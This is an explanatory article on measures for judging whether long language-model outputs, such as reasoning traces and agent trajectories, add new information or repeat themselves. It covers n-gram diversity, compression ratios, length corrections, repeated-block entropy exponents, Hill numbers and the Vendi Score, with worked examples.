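# Measuring whether long AI outputs add information or repeat themselves

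## Long AI outputs and what it means for them to add information

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce very long outputs. A model may write tens of thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a question. As an agent operating software on a user's behalf, it may take hundreds of actions in a row. Researchers have devised a range of measures to distinguish the parts of an output that add information from those that repeat earlier parts. These measures can give conflicting results for the same output because "adding information" has several meanings, and each measure captures only one or two of them.

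### How a model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka uses the prompt "Every effort moves you" as an example. If the software picks a comma, the next round starts from the prompt plus the comma. Generation stops when the software picks a special end marker, when the text reaches a length limit or when the application applies its own stopping rule.

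Everything the model has written becomes input for what it writes next, alongside the user's question. Written reasoning can help because every later step can use the intermediate results already written down. For the same reason, a phrase that has appeared twice can become more likely to appear a third time.

The software does not always pick the most likely token. Greedy decoding does, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and then rescaling, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before they are rescaled. Raschka gives an example with five candidate tokens whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07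 and 0.03. At a temperature of 0.5 these become roughly 0.734, 0.183, 0.066, 0.014 and 0.003. The order stays the same, but the most likely token takes a much larger share. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Dividing by zero is impossible, so most software treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding. Anthropic accepts only the default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so outsiders cannot test how the setting affects repetition in those models.

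Entropy measures the uncertainty before the model picks a token. A token's surprisal is the logarithm of one over its probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability one quarter has 2 bits, and a certain token has 0. Entropy is the average surprisal of all candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Raschka's five tokens have an entropy of 1.83 bits, which falls to 1.15 bits after the temperature change. Five equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 2.32 bits, the maximum for five candidates.

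### Traces and trajectories

A model's trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning it writes before its answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) represents the trace as a series of N steps followed by a final answer. Researchers decide where one step ends and the next begins. Some split the trace by sentence and others by paragraph, and this choice affects every later count of repeated steps.

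An agent's run produces a longer record, called a trajectory, of the agent's actions and the result of each. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) divides a search agent's trajectory into turns. Each turn has a thought, a call to a tool such as a search engine, and the evidence the tool returned, except the last, which has a thought and an answer.

Usage of "trace" and "trajectory" varies. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as two names for the complete record of one attempt. They are worth keeping apart because a trace contains only text the model wrote, whereas a trajectory also contains text from outside, which can include facts the model could not have produced by reasoning.

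### Four meanings of "adding information"

*The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) distinguishes three problems: how accurately symbols are transmitted, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively that meaning changes what the receiver does. Shannon's mathematics dealt with the first. Much of the difficulty in judging long AI outputs comes from using a measure suited to one of these problems to settle another.

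**New wording** is the easiest to check. A passage adds new wording if it contains words or sequences of words that have not occurred earlier in the run. The usual unit is the n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. A paraphrase adds new wording and almost nothing else, though a little unpredictability remains because its exact words are seldom certain in advance. For example, "The train leaves at noon" and "Departure is at twelve o'clock" share one word and no two-word sequence, but someone who has read one learns nothing from the other. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) include paraphrases and duplicates among the kinds of reasoning step that are correct but do not advance the reasoning.

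Detecting new ideas requires comparing meanings, which researchers mostly do with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The standard way to compare embeddings is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. Arrows that point the same way, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), score 1, and arrows at right angles, such as (1, 2) and (2, −1), score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

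Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) explain the advantage of embeddings over n-gram overlap in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. As passages grow longer, the n-gram overlap between a text and its paraphrase falls to zero, which wrongly suggests novelty, while their embeddings stay close. The paper aims to measure whether an output is new compared with the model's training data, not whether it adds anything to its own earlier text. Embeddings can also miss small differences that matter. "x = 3" and "x = −3" are nearly the same text, and the method does not guarantee that their embeddings lie far apart, although the difference may be all that matters in a piece of algebra.

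A text can add a new idea without any of the other three kinds of addition. Suppose it says "Anna is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl", and then "Anna is taller than Carl". The conclusion is new, but both of its four-word sequences had already appeared, and any attentive reader could have predicted it. If the question was how old Carl is, the conclusion doesn't help answer it.

Shannon's theory counts unpredictable text as information. A free choice among 16 equally likely messages amounts to 4 bits, whatever the messages are about. Weaver warned that in this theory "information must not be confused with meaning", since a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can contain exactly the same amount of information. If a model prints the letters H and T according to the toss of a fair coin, all eight possible three-letter sequences will almost certainly have occurred after a page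 or so. From then on, no later sequence of three is new, but each further letter still has a surprisal of 1 bit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the more everyday example of configuration files full of randomly generated keys and hashes, which have high entropy but contain almost nothing that anyone could learn.

Finzi and colleagues also describe a puzzle that applies to traces. In Shannon's theory, a deterministic process, one with no element of chance, cannot add information to its input. Greedy decoding is ideally such a process, because the prompt determines every token of the output, so ten thousand words of reasoning would add zero bits. Yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms with no outside input. Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by considering the observer's limits. A conclusion may follow from the prompt in principle and still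 be out of reach for anyone who has not done the computation. They propose a separate quantity, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. In practice, a figure for predictability means little until one knows whether the predictor was the model itself, a smaller model or a human reader.

**Progress** is the meaning closest to what users care about, and it comes in two forms. When a question has a known answer, progress can be measured by how much a step changes the probability the model assigns to that answer. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step's efficacy as the change it makes in the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, given the question and the trace so far. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses a similar quantity for an agent's turns, the change in the probability of the true answer,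 and calls it information gain.

Zhou and colleagues use this problem as an illustration: solve x² = 9 and report the positive solution. A trace finds the roots 3 and −3, then repeats that the problem asks for the positive one. The reminder has no new wording or idea, and it is easy to predict because it nearly copies the question. But suppose the model gave the answer 3 a probability of 0.5 before the reminder and 0.9 after it. The probability has risen by 0.4, and its natural logarithm by 0.59. This needed restatement therefore counts as progress, although it gets no credit on any other test. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Echoes as Anchors* that something similar happens regularly. Reasoning models often begin a trace by restating the question, which in the paper's account helps return the model's attention to the details of the problem.

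Measuring progress by likelihood requires knowing the correct answer, and it can miss a step that prepares for a later deduction, because such a step may not change the likelihood when it appears. Zhou and colleagues therefore also label how steps depend on one another. A later step may need an earlier one as support, use it as helpful context, or only restate it. Lee and Yu's method does not require the correct answer. They measure how much the embedding of the whole text changes when a step is added. A digression also changes the embedding, so they separately score how similar each step is to the original question.

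For agents, progress can also mean learning or changing a fact about the environment. The agent's own words are poor evidence of this. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the real outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Conversely, a run can gain something even when the agent's actions look entirely repetitive. Suppose an agent searches for a seat on a full flight every ten minutes. Five searches return nothing and the sixth returns a free seat. The sixth search has the same wording and purpose as the others, and anyone could have predicted that the agent would make it, so the gain comes entirely from the result.

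*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by counting a step as a looping action only if the same call, with the same arguments, returned the same result earlier in the run. Under this definition, the sixth search is not a looping action. The second to fifth are, although repeating the search was sensible for a traveller hoping for a cancellation.

### Two invented runs

Order matters as much as content, which is easy to check by hand with two invented runs of 20 steps. Each letter stands for one step, and steps share a letter when they express the same idea.

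- Looping run: A B C D E F G H A B A B A B A B A B A B
- Revisiting run: A B C A D B A E B F A B A G B A B H A B

Both runs contain seven A's, seven B's and one each of C, D, E, F, G and H, but the ideas appear at different points. Any measure based only on how often each idea occurs, such as the effective numbers ecologists use to describe species diversity, must give both runs the same score.

| Distinct ideas so far | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 12 | Step 16 | Step 20 |
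|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping run | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Revisiting run | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The looping run has all eight ideas by step 8. Its remaining twelve steps are a loop, a stretch in which a run repeats earlier steps and adds nothing new. The revisiting run reaches D at step 5, E at step 8, F at step 10, G at step 14 and H only at step 18. In between, it repeatedly returns to A and B and then moves on to a new idea, which is called revisiting.

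A crude stopping rule that doesn't distinguish looping from revisiting can cut off new ideas. If software halts a run after three steps in a row without a new idea, it stops the looping run at step 11 and avoids nine wasted steps, but it also stops the revisiting run at step 13, before G and H. A limit of four steps would stop the looping run at step 12 and let the revisiting run finish, but only because of how long the gaps between new ideas are in these two runs.

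The letters can be assigned only after someone has sorted the steps into ideas, which is the hard part with real text, and they do not show whether an idea was useful. If the answer depended on H, the looping run reached it ten steps before the revisiting run did. A reader also cannot always tell revisiting from looping while a run is still going. Steps 15 to 17 of the revisiting run read B A B, just like part of the looping run's tail, and only the arrival of H at step 18 shows that the run was not stuck in a loop. The run ends too soon to show whether its last two steps, A and B, begin another return or a loop.

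## Counting repeated wording

The simplest measures of repetition count words regardless of meaning. The best known is the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words in a text (types) by the total number of words (tokens, in the older linguistic sense). "The cat saw the dog" has four types and five tokens, so its ratio is 0.8. If each letter is treated as a word, both of the invented runs have 8 types and 20 tokens, so both have a ratio of 0.4.

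### Distinct-n, self-repetition and compression

Distinct-n applies the same division to n-grams. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. A run of 20 steps has 19 pairs. The looping run contains only AB, BC, CD, DE, EF, FG, GH, HA and BA, so it scores 9 of 19, or 0.47. The revisiting run scores 14 of 19, or 0.74, because it keeps moving to different steps after returning to A and B. The gap widens with sequences of four, where the looping run scores 10 of 17 and the revisiting run scores 17 of 17.

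Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 to assess chatbots that gave dull replies. "I don't know" and three other stock phrases made up 32% of one system's responses. For distinct-2, they divided the number of different word pairs by the number of words instead of the number of pairs, which would give 9/20 for the looping run and 14/20 for the revisiting run. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, examined 188 papers that measure diversity and found that 43 of them use measures from the type-token family. Some authors have since used the name "distinct-n" for a plain count with no division, so two papers' figures are comparable only if their formulas match. Others report the complement, the share of n-grams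 in an output that are duplicates, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes as seq-rep-n. For pairs, it is 10/19 in the looping run and 5/19 in the revisiting run.

Self-repetition measures how often word sequences recur across separate texts. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) take each four-word sequence in a text and count how many other texts contain it. They add up these counts for each text, add 1, take the logarithm, and average the results over all texts. The measure was designed to detect stock phrases that a model uses in answer after answer. Applying it to a single trace would mean treating each paragraph as a separate text.

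The compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. A 100-kilobyte file that shrinks to 40 kilobytes has a ratio of 2.5. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. But gzip searches only the previous 32,000 characters or so, which is less than the length of many reasoning traces, so it misses passages that recur after a longer gap. Shaib and colleagues also compress the sequence of grammatical labels (noun, verb and so on) in place of the words, which detects sentence patterns that recur with different vocabulary.

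### Why the scores fall as text grows

Every added word raises the total by one, but only a new word raises the number of types. Common words soon recur, so vocabulary grows more slowly than text, a regularity known as the Herdan-Heaps law. If vocabulary grew with the square root of length, a text four times as long would have twice as many types and half the type-token ratio, even if it were written in the same way. In the extreme case of the page of coin tosses, distinct-3 is at most 8/998, or 0.008, after 1,000 tosses and about a tenth of that after 10,000.

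Li, Galley and colleagues divided by length "to avoid favoring long sentences", but the division favors short ones, as Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) showed in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*. The score fell sharply as length increased, both in artificial texts they drew from one fixed distribution of words and in real film subtitles. Compression ratios also make longer texts look more repetitive. In the data of Shaib and colleagues, full news articles averaging 452 words have a ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles have a ratio of 2.37.

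The bias matters when people use such scores to choose between texts. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, reproduced a method that uses entropy to select varied stories as training examples. The stories it chose averaged about 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected. The bias also distorts comparisons between models. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, point out that tuning a model on human preferences tends to lengthen its answers, which lowers their n-gram diversity even if the content stays varied.

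*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) plotted vocabulary against the amount of text and found that vocabulary grew much faster in human writing than in model writing, so length does not explain every difference. A curve like this is more useful than a single ratio because it allows comparison at equal lengths.

### Corrections for length

The crudest correction is to cut all texts to the same length. *SPA* (2026), a study of rewritten training texts, discards samples under 100 words and cuts the rest to 100. This is a poor choice for long traces because it removes loops that start after the cutoff. When the two invented runs are cut to eight steps, both score 7 of 7 on distinct-2.

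The moving-average type-token ratio uses the whole text. It computes the ratio for words 1 to 50, then 2 to 51, and so on, and averages the results. With a window of four steps, the looping run averages 0.72 and the revisiting run 0.82. The individual windows show the difference more clearly than the averages do. The looping run falls from 1 to 0.5 and stays there, while the revisiting run never drops below 0.75. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, likewise recommends the measure for following changes through a long text but doubts its value as an overall score, because words near either end fall into fewer windows and so count for less.

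A worse defect of windows is that they can miss loops longer than the window. If a model writes a 200-word paragraph and then repeats it word for word until it reaches its length limit, no 50-word window contains two copies of the same passage, so the score stays as high as it was in the first paragraph. *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* (Bestgen, 2024) describes the milder case of an essay whose conclusion repeats its introduction.

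HD-D, an alternative that Bestgen reviews, averages the type-token ratio over all possible random samples of a fixed size, usually 42 words. It detects repeats at any distance, but it ignores word order, so it would give the two invented runs identical scores. On three collections of texts by learners of English, Bestgen found that measures which reduce texts to a common length remove the length bias. Their results depend, however, on the length the researcher picks.

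Liu and colleagues instead divide the number of types by the number expected by chance. If a vocabulary has V equally likely words, a text of C words should contain V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] different words on average. The invented runs use 8 letters, which make 64 possible pairs, so the formula gives 16.6 expected distinct pairs among 19. The looping run then scores 9/16.6, or 0.54, and the revisiting run scores 0.85. Across ten dialogue systems, the corrected score for single words matched human ratings of diversity somewhat better than the original did (a correlation of 0.70 against 0.67 on one dataset and 0.60 against 0.56 on the other). The corrected score still fell with length on text from Twitter, and Liu and colleagues advise testing it on the data at hand before using it.

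The correction has almost no effect for sequences of two or more tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) extends it to n-grams by raising the vocabulary size to the power n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are ten billion possible pairs, so the formula predicts practically no chance repeats in a text of 10,000 tokens. The expected number of distinct pairs is then almost equal to the total number of pairs, so the corrected score has nearly the same length bias as distinct-2.

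For tasks with a natural length, Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, add a text's distance from a target length to the denominator of the type-token ratio. For any text below the target, the denominator then equals the target, so the score is proportional to the number of different words. With a target of 400 words, the correlation between score and length in their data was +0.91. The method suits someone choosing among 400-word scripts, but it is of little use for reasoning traces, which have no target length.

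### Which measures proved informative

Shaib and colleagues studied which of the many overlapping scores provide information that the others don't. They had six language models summarize 500 articles from each of two news collections, computed the scores for the summaries and for human-written texts, and checked how closely the scores correlated.

The compression ratio tracked most of the n-gram scores, so it can stand in for them, and it is far quicker to compute than measures that compare every pair of texts. Compressing grammatical labels revealed the most differences between human and model writing. Self-repetition and Self-BLEU, which averages the word overlap between pairs of texts, each correlated only moderately with the other scores, so both are worth reporting separately. A score that compared texts by their embeddings hardly varied between sources.

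Shaib and colleagues found that summary length changed how models ranked by compression ratio. On one collection, StableLM's summaries averaged 133 words and had a ratio of 2.72, while GPT-4's averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36. When the researchers cut the summaries to equal length, the ratios were 2.39 and 2.29, so most of the apparent difference had come from length. Llama-2 rose from second place, at 2.54, to first, at 2.96. They conclude that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. Their evidence comes from short summaries and mostly concerns repetition between texts, so it is more useful for choosing measures than for predicting scores within a long trace.

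### Repeated blocks in very long texts

Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, studies repetition within single texts of up to about 600,000 characters. Instead of fixing one n, the method follows repetition across block lengths. A block is any run of m consecutive characters, T_m is the number of blocks in the text, and K_m is the number of different ones. The number of repeats is

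D_m = T_m − K_m.

The word "banana" has five blocks of length 2: ba, an, na, an, na. Three are distinct, so D_2 = 5 − 3 = 2. At length 3 there is one repeat (ana), and at length 4 there are none. D_m divided by T_m is the share of duplicates described earlier, counted in characters. In Margaret Pedler's novel *The Hermit of Far End*, repeats occur in blocks of up to nearly 60 characters. In a shuffled copy, they stop at a much shorter length.

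The raw count depends heavily on the length of the text, so Tanaka-Ishii relates it to entropy. A block with probability p is absent from all T_m positions with probability (1 − p)^T_m. Adding up each block's chance of appearing at least once gives the expected K_m. When this is subtracted from T_m, the terms in p cancel, and what remains depends on the sums of p², p³ and higher powers over all blocks. Those sums also define the Rényi entropies, a family that includes Shannon's entropy as a limiting case:

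H_α(m) = (1/(1 − α)) × log₂ Σ p^α.

At α = 2, the sum is the probability that two blocks drawn at random are the same. For the pairs in "banana", this probability is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, which gives an entropy of 1.47 bits. Larger values of α give more weight to frequent blocks. For real texts, Tanaka-Ishii leaves out blocks that occur fewer than α times, because including them produced wrong values for simulated coin tosses, where the correct value is known.

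The next step is to see how the entropy grows with block length. For coin tosses it rises by one bit per symbol. In language it rises more slowly, because the start of a phrase limits how it can continue. Let S_m be the effective number of possible blocks of length m. Tanaka-Ishii compares two descriptions of its growth:

- Power law: log₂ S_m is proportional to m^β. With β = 0.5, doubling the block length multiplies log₂ S_m by 1.41.
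- Log-power: log₂ S_m is proportional to (log₂ m)^γ. With γ = 1, doubling the block length only adds a fixed amount.

In Tanaka-Ishii's interpretation, power-law growth fits a text that keeps introducing new structure, and log-power growth fits one that mostly recombines existing structure.

Even a novel is too short to contain every possible long block, so S_m must be inferred from the repeats. If each block were drawn at random from equally common types, with λ = T_m/S_m blocks per type, the expected share of repeats would be 1 − (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. Under this model, a text in which 37% of blocks are repeats has a λ of about 1. λ also gives the correction for limited length, which adds exactly one bit to the measured entropy at α = 2 and λ = 1. Tanaka-Ishii then fits β and γ to the corrected values.

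The main experiment covered 400 stories, 100 from each of four GPT models. The prompt asked for a story of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts, but the models wrote very different amounts. For each model's set, Tanaka-Ishii drew 100 human-written texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books. The table gives the mean exponents at α = 2.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | β, model | β, human | γ, model | γ, human |
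|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 | 1.031 | 0.892 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 | 1.043 | 0.882 |

The oldest model had lower exponents than the human texts, which means it reused the same strings more. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 had clearly higher exponents than the human texts. In Welch t-tests, which compare two averages without assuming equal spread, the probability of differences this large arising by chance was practically zero for both models and both exponents. The two longest sets of human texts did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.12 for β and 0.94 for γ). Individual human texts varied much more than the stories of any one model.

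The newer models repeat long strings less than human authors do, but Tanaka-Ishii does not treat this as a strength. A novel returns to its names, phrases and earlier events over hundreds of pages. Tanaka-Ishii interprets the lower repetition as a sign that the models rely more on structure they produce locally and refer back less. The study did not test what causes the pattern.

Tanaka-Ishii describes both exponents as rising steadily with model size, but β dips slightly from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5. Part of the rise in γ may come from text length. At α = 3, the mean γ for human texts rises from 0.71 to 0.84 as the texts get longer, about half of the models' rise from 0.69 to 0.97. Length is less likely to explain the rise in β, because the human values at α = 3 stay between 0.41 and 0.43. It is less certain which of the two growth laws is better, since both fit most texts well. At α = 2, the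 log-power form fits better in 33 of the 100 shortest human texts and in 66 of the 100 longest.

The length of the longest repeated string is a simpler statistic, but it would not have shown the difference between GPT-5 and human authors, because that length grows with the text at much the same rate for both. It is also an unstable measure. The complete works of Shakespeare contain repeats of about 350 characters, yet the entropy almost stops growing at blocks of about 50 characters.

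In a different kind of test, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared short news paragraphs by older base models and newer instruction-tuned ones, and found that the newer models used a narrower range of grammatical word types. The two results are compatible, since a model can avoid repeating its own strings within a story and still use a small set of constructions across thousands of paragraphs.

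### Justified repetition and paraphrased loops

Some texts repeat wording because their job requires it. A song returns to its refrain after each verse. A contract uses the same defined term every time, since a synonym might suggest a different thing. Code that checks ten fields of a form may contain ten nearly identical lines, each of them needed, although a programmer could often replace them with one function. Proofs by cases are the example closest to a reasoning trace. Here is the outline of a proof that a square number never leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3:

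"If n is 3k, n² leaves remainder 0. If n is 3k+1, n² leaves remainder 1. If n is 3k+2, n² leaves remainder 1."

Compare it with a model going round in circles:

"Let me check the sum again. I should verify that total once more. Better go over this addition another time."

Of the proof's 23 word pairs, 14 are distinct, which gives it a distinct-2 of 0.61 even though every sentence is necessary. The second passage states one intention three times without repeating a word, so its type-token ratio and distinct-2 are both 1. The two passages are almost the same length, so no length correction can reverse their ranking.

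Longer sequences help with the proof, where 20 of the 21 four-word sequences are distinct because each case soon departs from the one before. They do not help with a refrain, which repeats whole lines, but a rule can also require many occurrences. Few songs or contracts would trigger a detector that requires the same 30-gram to appear at least 20 times. A detector can also check the text between the repeats. A refrain alternates with new verses, as A and B alternate with new letters in the revisiting run, whereas a verbatim loop has nothing new in between.

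None of these adjustments detects loops that repeat the same content in different words. A stricter rule makes them harder to detect, since changing a few words is enough to prevent a 30-gram match. Vocabulary curves can miss them too, because a run's vocabulary can keep growing while its range of meanings narrows. A low count of repeated wording therefore rules out only verbatim loops.

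## Counting distinct ideas with measures from ecology

A model stuck in a loop can reword the same few ideas on every pass, so counting distinct ideas can detect repetition that counting words misses. This requires grouping the steps of a trace by idea, then turning the number of steps in each group into a single measure of diversity. Ecologists have worked on the second task for decades, using counts of the individuals of each species in a habitat. Researchers who study language models have borrowed their formulas, but some of the underlying assumptions fit species better than they fit reasoning.

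### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, separates three properties that people often confuse when they call a collection diverse. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly items are spread across the types, and disparity is how much the types differ from one another. Estève and colleagues give examples from biology. A community of 20 species has more variety than one of 10. Three species with 100 specimens each are better balanced than three with 150, 100 and 50. Five species of bird and five of insect are more disparate than ten species of insect.

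The two invented runs have a variety of 8 and poor balance, since A and B account for 14 of the 20 steps. Their disparity is unknown because the letters do not show whether A and B are two unrelated plans or two ways of checking the same sum.

Estève and colleagues used Stirling's scheme to classify the diversity measures used in language processing. They searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers in the field, for titles from January 2019 to July 2024 that contained "diverse" or "diversity". Of the 308 papers they found, the 188 that measured diversity used about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Some names referred to more than one formula. Most papers gave no reason for their choice of measure.

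About half of the measures did not fit Stirling's scheme. The type-token ratio and its relatives, such as distinct-n, did not fit because a text can gain new types and still get a lower ratio. Of the papers using measures that did fit, 78 simply counted types, 52 averaged the distances between items, and only three measured balance alone. Estève and colleagues found no measure that combined disparity with variety or balance, although ecology has had such measures for some time.

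### Hill numbers

Mark Hill, in *Diversity and Evenness* (1973), showed that there is a continuum of diversity measures which differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer species. Each one estimates an effective number of species, meaning the number of equally common species that would give the same result. If p_i is the share of the sample that belongs to type i, the Hill number of order q is

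D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

At q = 0, every share raised to the power of zero is 1, so the sum counts the types. At q = 2, the formula becomes 1/Σp², where Σp² is again the probability that two random draws match. At q = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches a definite value:

D_1 = exp(Σ p_i × ln(1/p_i)).

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy with natural logarithms. Here it measures uncertainty about which idea a randomly chosen step contains, not the model's uncertainty about its next token.

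In both invented runs, A and B each have a share of 0.35 and the other six ideas have 0.05 each.

- q = 0: there are 8 types, so D_0 = 8.
- q = 1: exp(2 × 0.35 × ln(1/0.35) + 6 × 0.05 × ln(1/0.05)) = exp(0.735 + 0.899), or about 5.12.
- q = 2: 1/(2 × 0.35² + 6 × 0.05²) = 1/0.26, or about 3.85.

Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, describe the three orders as the diversity of all species, of typical species and of dominant species, and advise reporting all three. The choice of order matters when a run loops. If the looping run kept alternating between A and B for another 20 steps, D_0 would stay at 8, because a count of distinct ideas can't fall as a run gets longer. D_1 would drop to 3.60 and D_2 to 2.74, and both would keep falling toward 2 if the loop continued.

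Many papers report entropy and call it diversity. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, objects that this is like using the radius of a sphere in place of its volume. Eight equally common species have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4 bits, so when diversity doubles, entropy rises by only a third, while the Hill number doubles from 8 to 16.

Jost shows the practical consequence with two imaginary bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and none in common. Each community contains half of the combined diversity, and Hill numbers give that ratio, 0.5, at all three orders. Dividing the Shannon entropy of one community by that of the two combined gives 0.85, which an unwary reader would take for strong overlap. Someone who compared two traces this way could conclude that they contained mostly the same ideas when they shared none.

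### Similar ideas and the Vendi Score

Hill numbers treat any two types as completely different. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, call this naive because it makes six species of barnacle as diverse as six dramatically different species. Their formula adds a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of types. It replaces each type's share with its ordinariness, the average similarity between a member of that type and a random member of the whole sample. If A and B each have a share of 0.35, a similarity of 0.8 to each other and no similarity to other types, the ordinariness of A is 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.63. At q = 2, the result is one divided by the average similarity of two random draws. This lowers the score of the invented runs from 3.85 to 2.19.

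Leinster and Cobbold point out that the method works without a definition of species. Microbiologists often cannot agree on how to divide microbes into species, but they can measure how similar two samples are. Text has the same problem, since few traces divide neatly into ideas.

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, developed a related measure for machine learning. It starts from a table K with one row and one column for each of the n items, which contains the similarity of every pair and a 1 wherever an item meets itself. The next step is to divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues. When a matrix multiplies a vector, it usually changes the vector's direction. For a few special directions it only stretches or shrinks the vector, and the factors by which it does so are the eigenvalues. If the similarities meet a technical condition, which cosine similarity between embeddings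 satisfies, the eigenvalues λ_i are never negative and add up to 1. They can therefore take the place of shares in the formula for D_1:

Vendi Score = exp(Σ λ_i × ln(1/λ_i)).

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) proved in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that when different types have no similarity, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the types' shares. For the invented runs, two eigenvalues are 0.35 and six are 0.05, so the Vendi Score is 5.12, the same as the Hill number.

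Now suppose that A and B have a similarity of 0.8. Their two eigenvalues become 0.35 × 1.8 = 0.63 and 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, while the other six stay at 0.05. The larger one roughly reflects what A and B share, and the smaller one how they differ. The score is exp(0.291 + 0.186 + 0.899), or about 3.96. With a similarity of 1, A and B would count as a single idea and the score would be 3.15.

Leinster and Cobbold's formula gives 3.39 for the same case at q = 1, so figures from the two methods are not interchangeable. Friedman and Dieng prefer eigenvalues because eigenvalues reflect correlations between features. For example, a collection in which color and shape vary independently gets a higher Vendi Score than one in which every circle is red and every square is blue.

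Pasarkar and Dieng extended the score to other values of q. At infinite q, the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue and is very sensitive to duplicates. For the invented runs, it is 1/0.35 = 2.86 if A and B are unrelated and 1/0.63 = 1.59 if their similarity is 0.8. Based on experiments with image generators, they recommended q between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite q for measuring duplication.

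All of these scores depend on how similarity is measured. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, applied Leinster and Cobbold's formula to the landmarks in AI-generated pictures of Vienna. They calculated similarity from the number of links between two landmarks in Wikidata, a public database of concepts. Two churches, St. Stephen's Cathedral and the Karlskirche, are three links apart and get a similarity of 0.25. The cathedral and the State Opera are four links apart and get 0.2, which is only slightly lower, although most visitors would find the two churches much more alike.

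Embeddings raise a similar problem. If an embedding model assigned a similarity of 0.3 to every pair of unrelated sentences, a run of 20 unrelated steps would have a Vendi Score of 13.4 instead of 20. Vendi Scores, including those that researchers have computed for runs of 1,000 rounds, are comparable only if they come from the same embedding model.

### Coverage, rarefaction and the accumulation curve

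An accumulation curve plots the number of distinct types against the number of items examined. The counts of distinct ideas at steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 of the invented runs are points on such curves. A curve that is still climbing at the end suggests that a longer sample would reveal more types. This makes samples of different lengths hard to compare, as it did with vocabulary.

Ecologists' usual remedy is rarefaction, which calculates how many types a smaller random sample would contain on average. If type i occurs X_i times among n items, the chance that a random sample of m items misses it is the number of ways to choose m items from the n − X_i others, divided by the number of ways to choose m from all n. Subtracting that chance from 1 for each type and adding the results gives the expected number of types. For 8 random steps from either invented run, the expected number is 4.4.

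Samples of equal size may not be equally complete. A hundred beetles might include nearly every species in a habitat with few species, but only a small fraction of the species in a habitat with many. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, therefore cut samples to equal coverage. Coverage is the share of all individuals in the habitat, caught or not, that belong to species already in the sample. They applied the method to beetles from two forest sites at Osa in Costa Rica.

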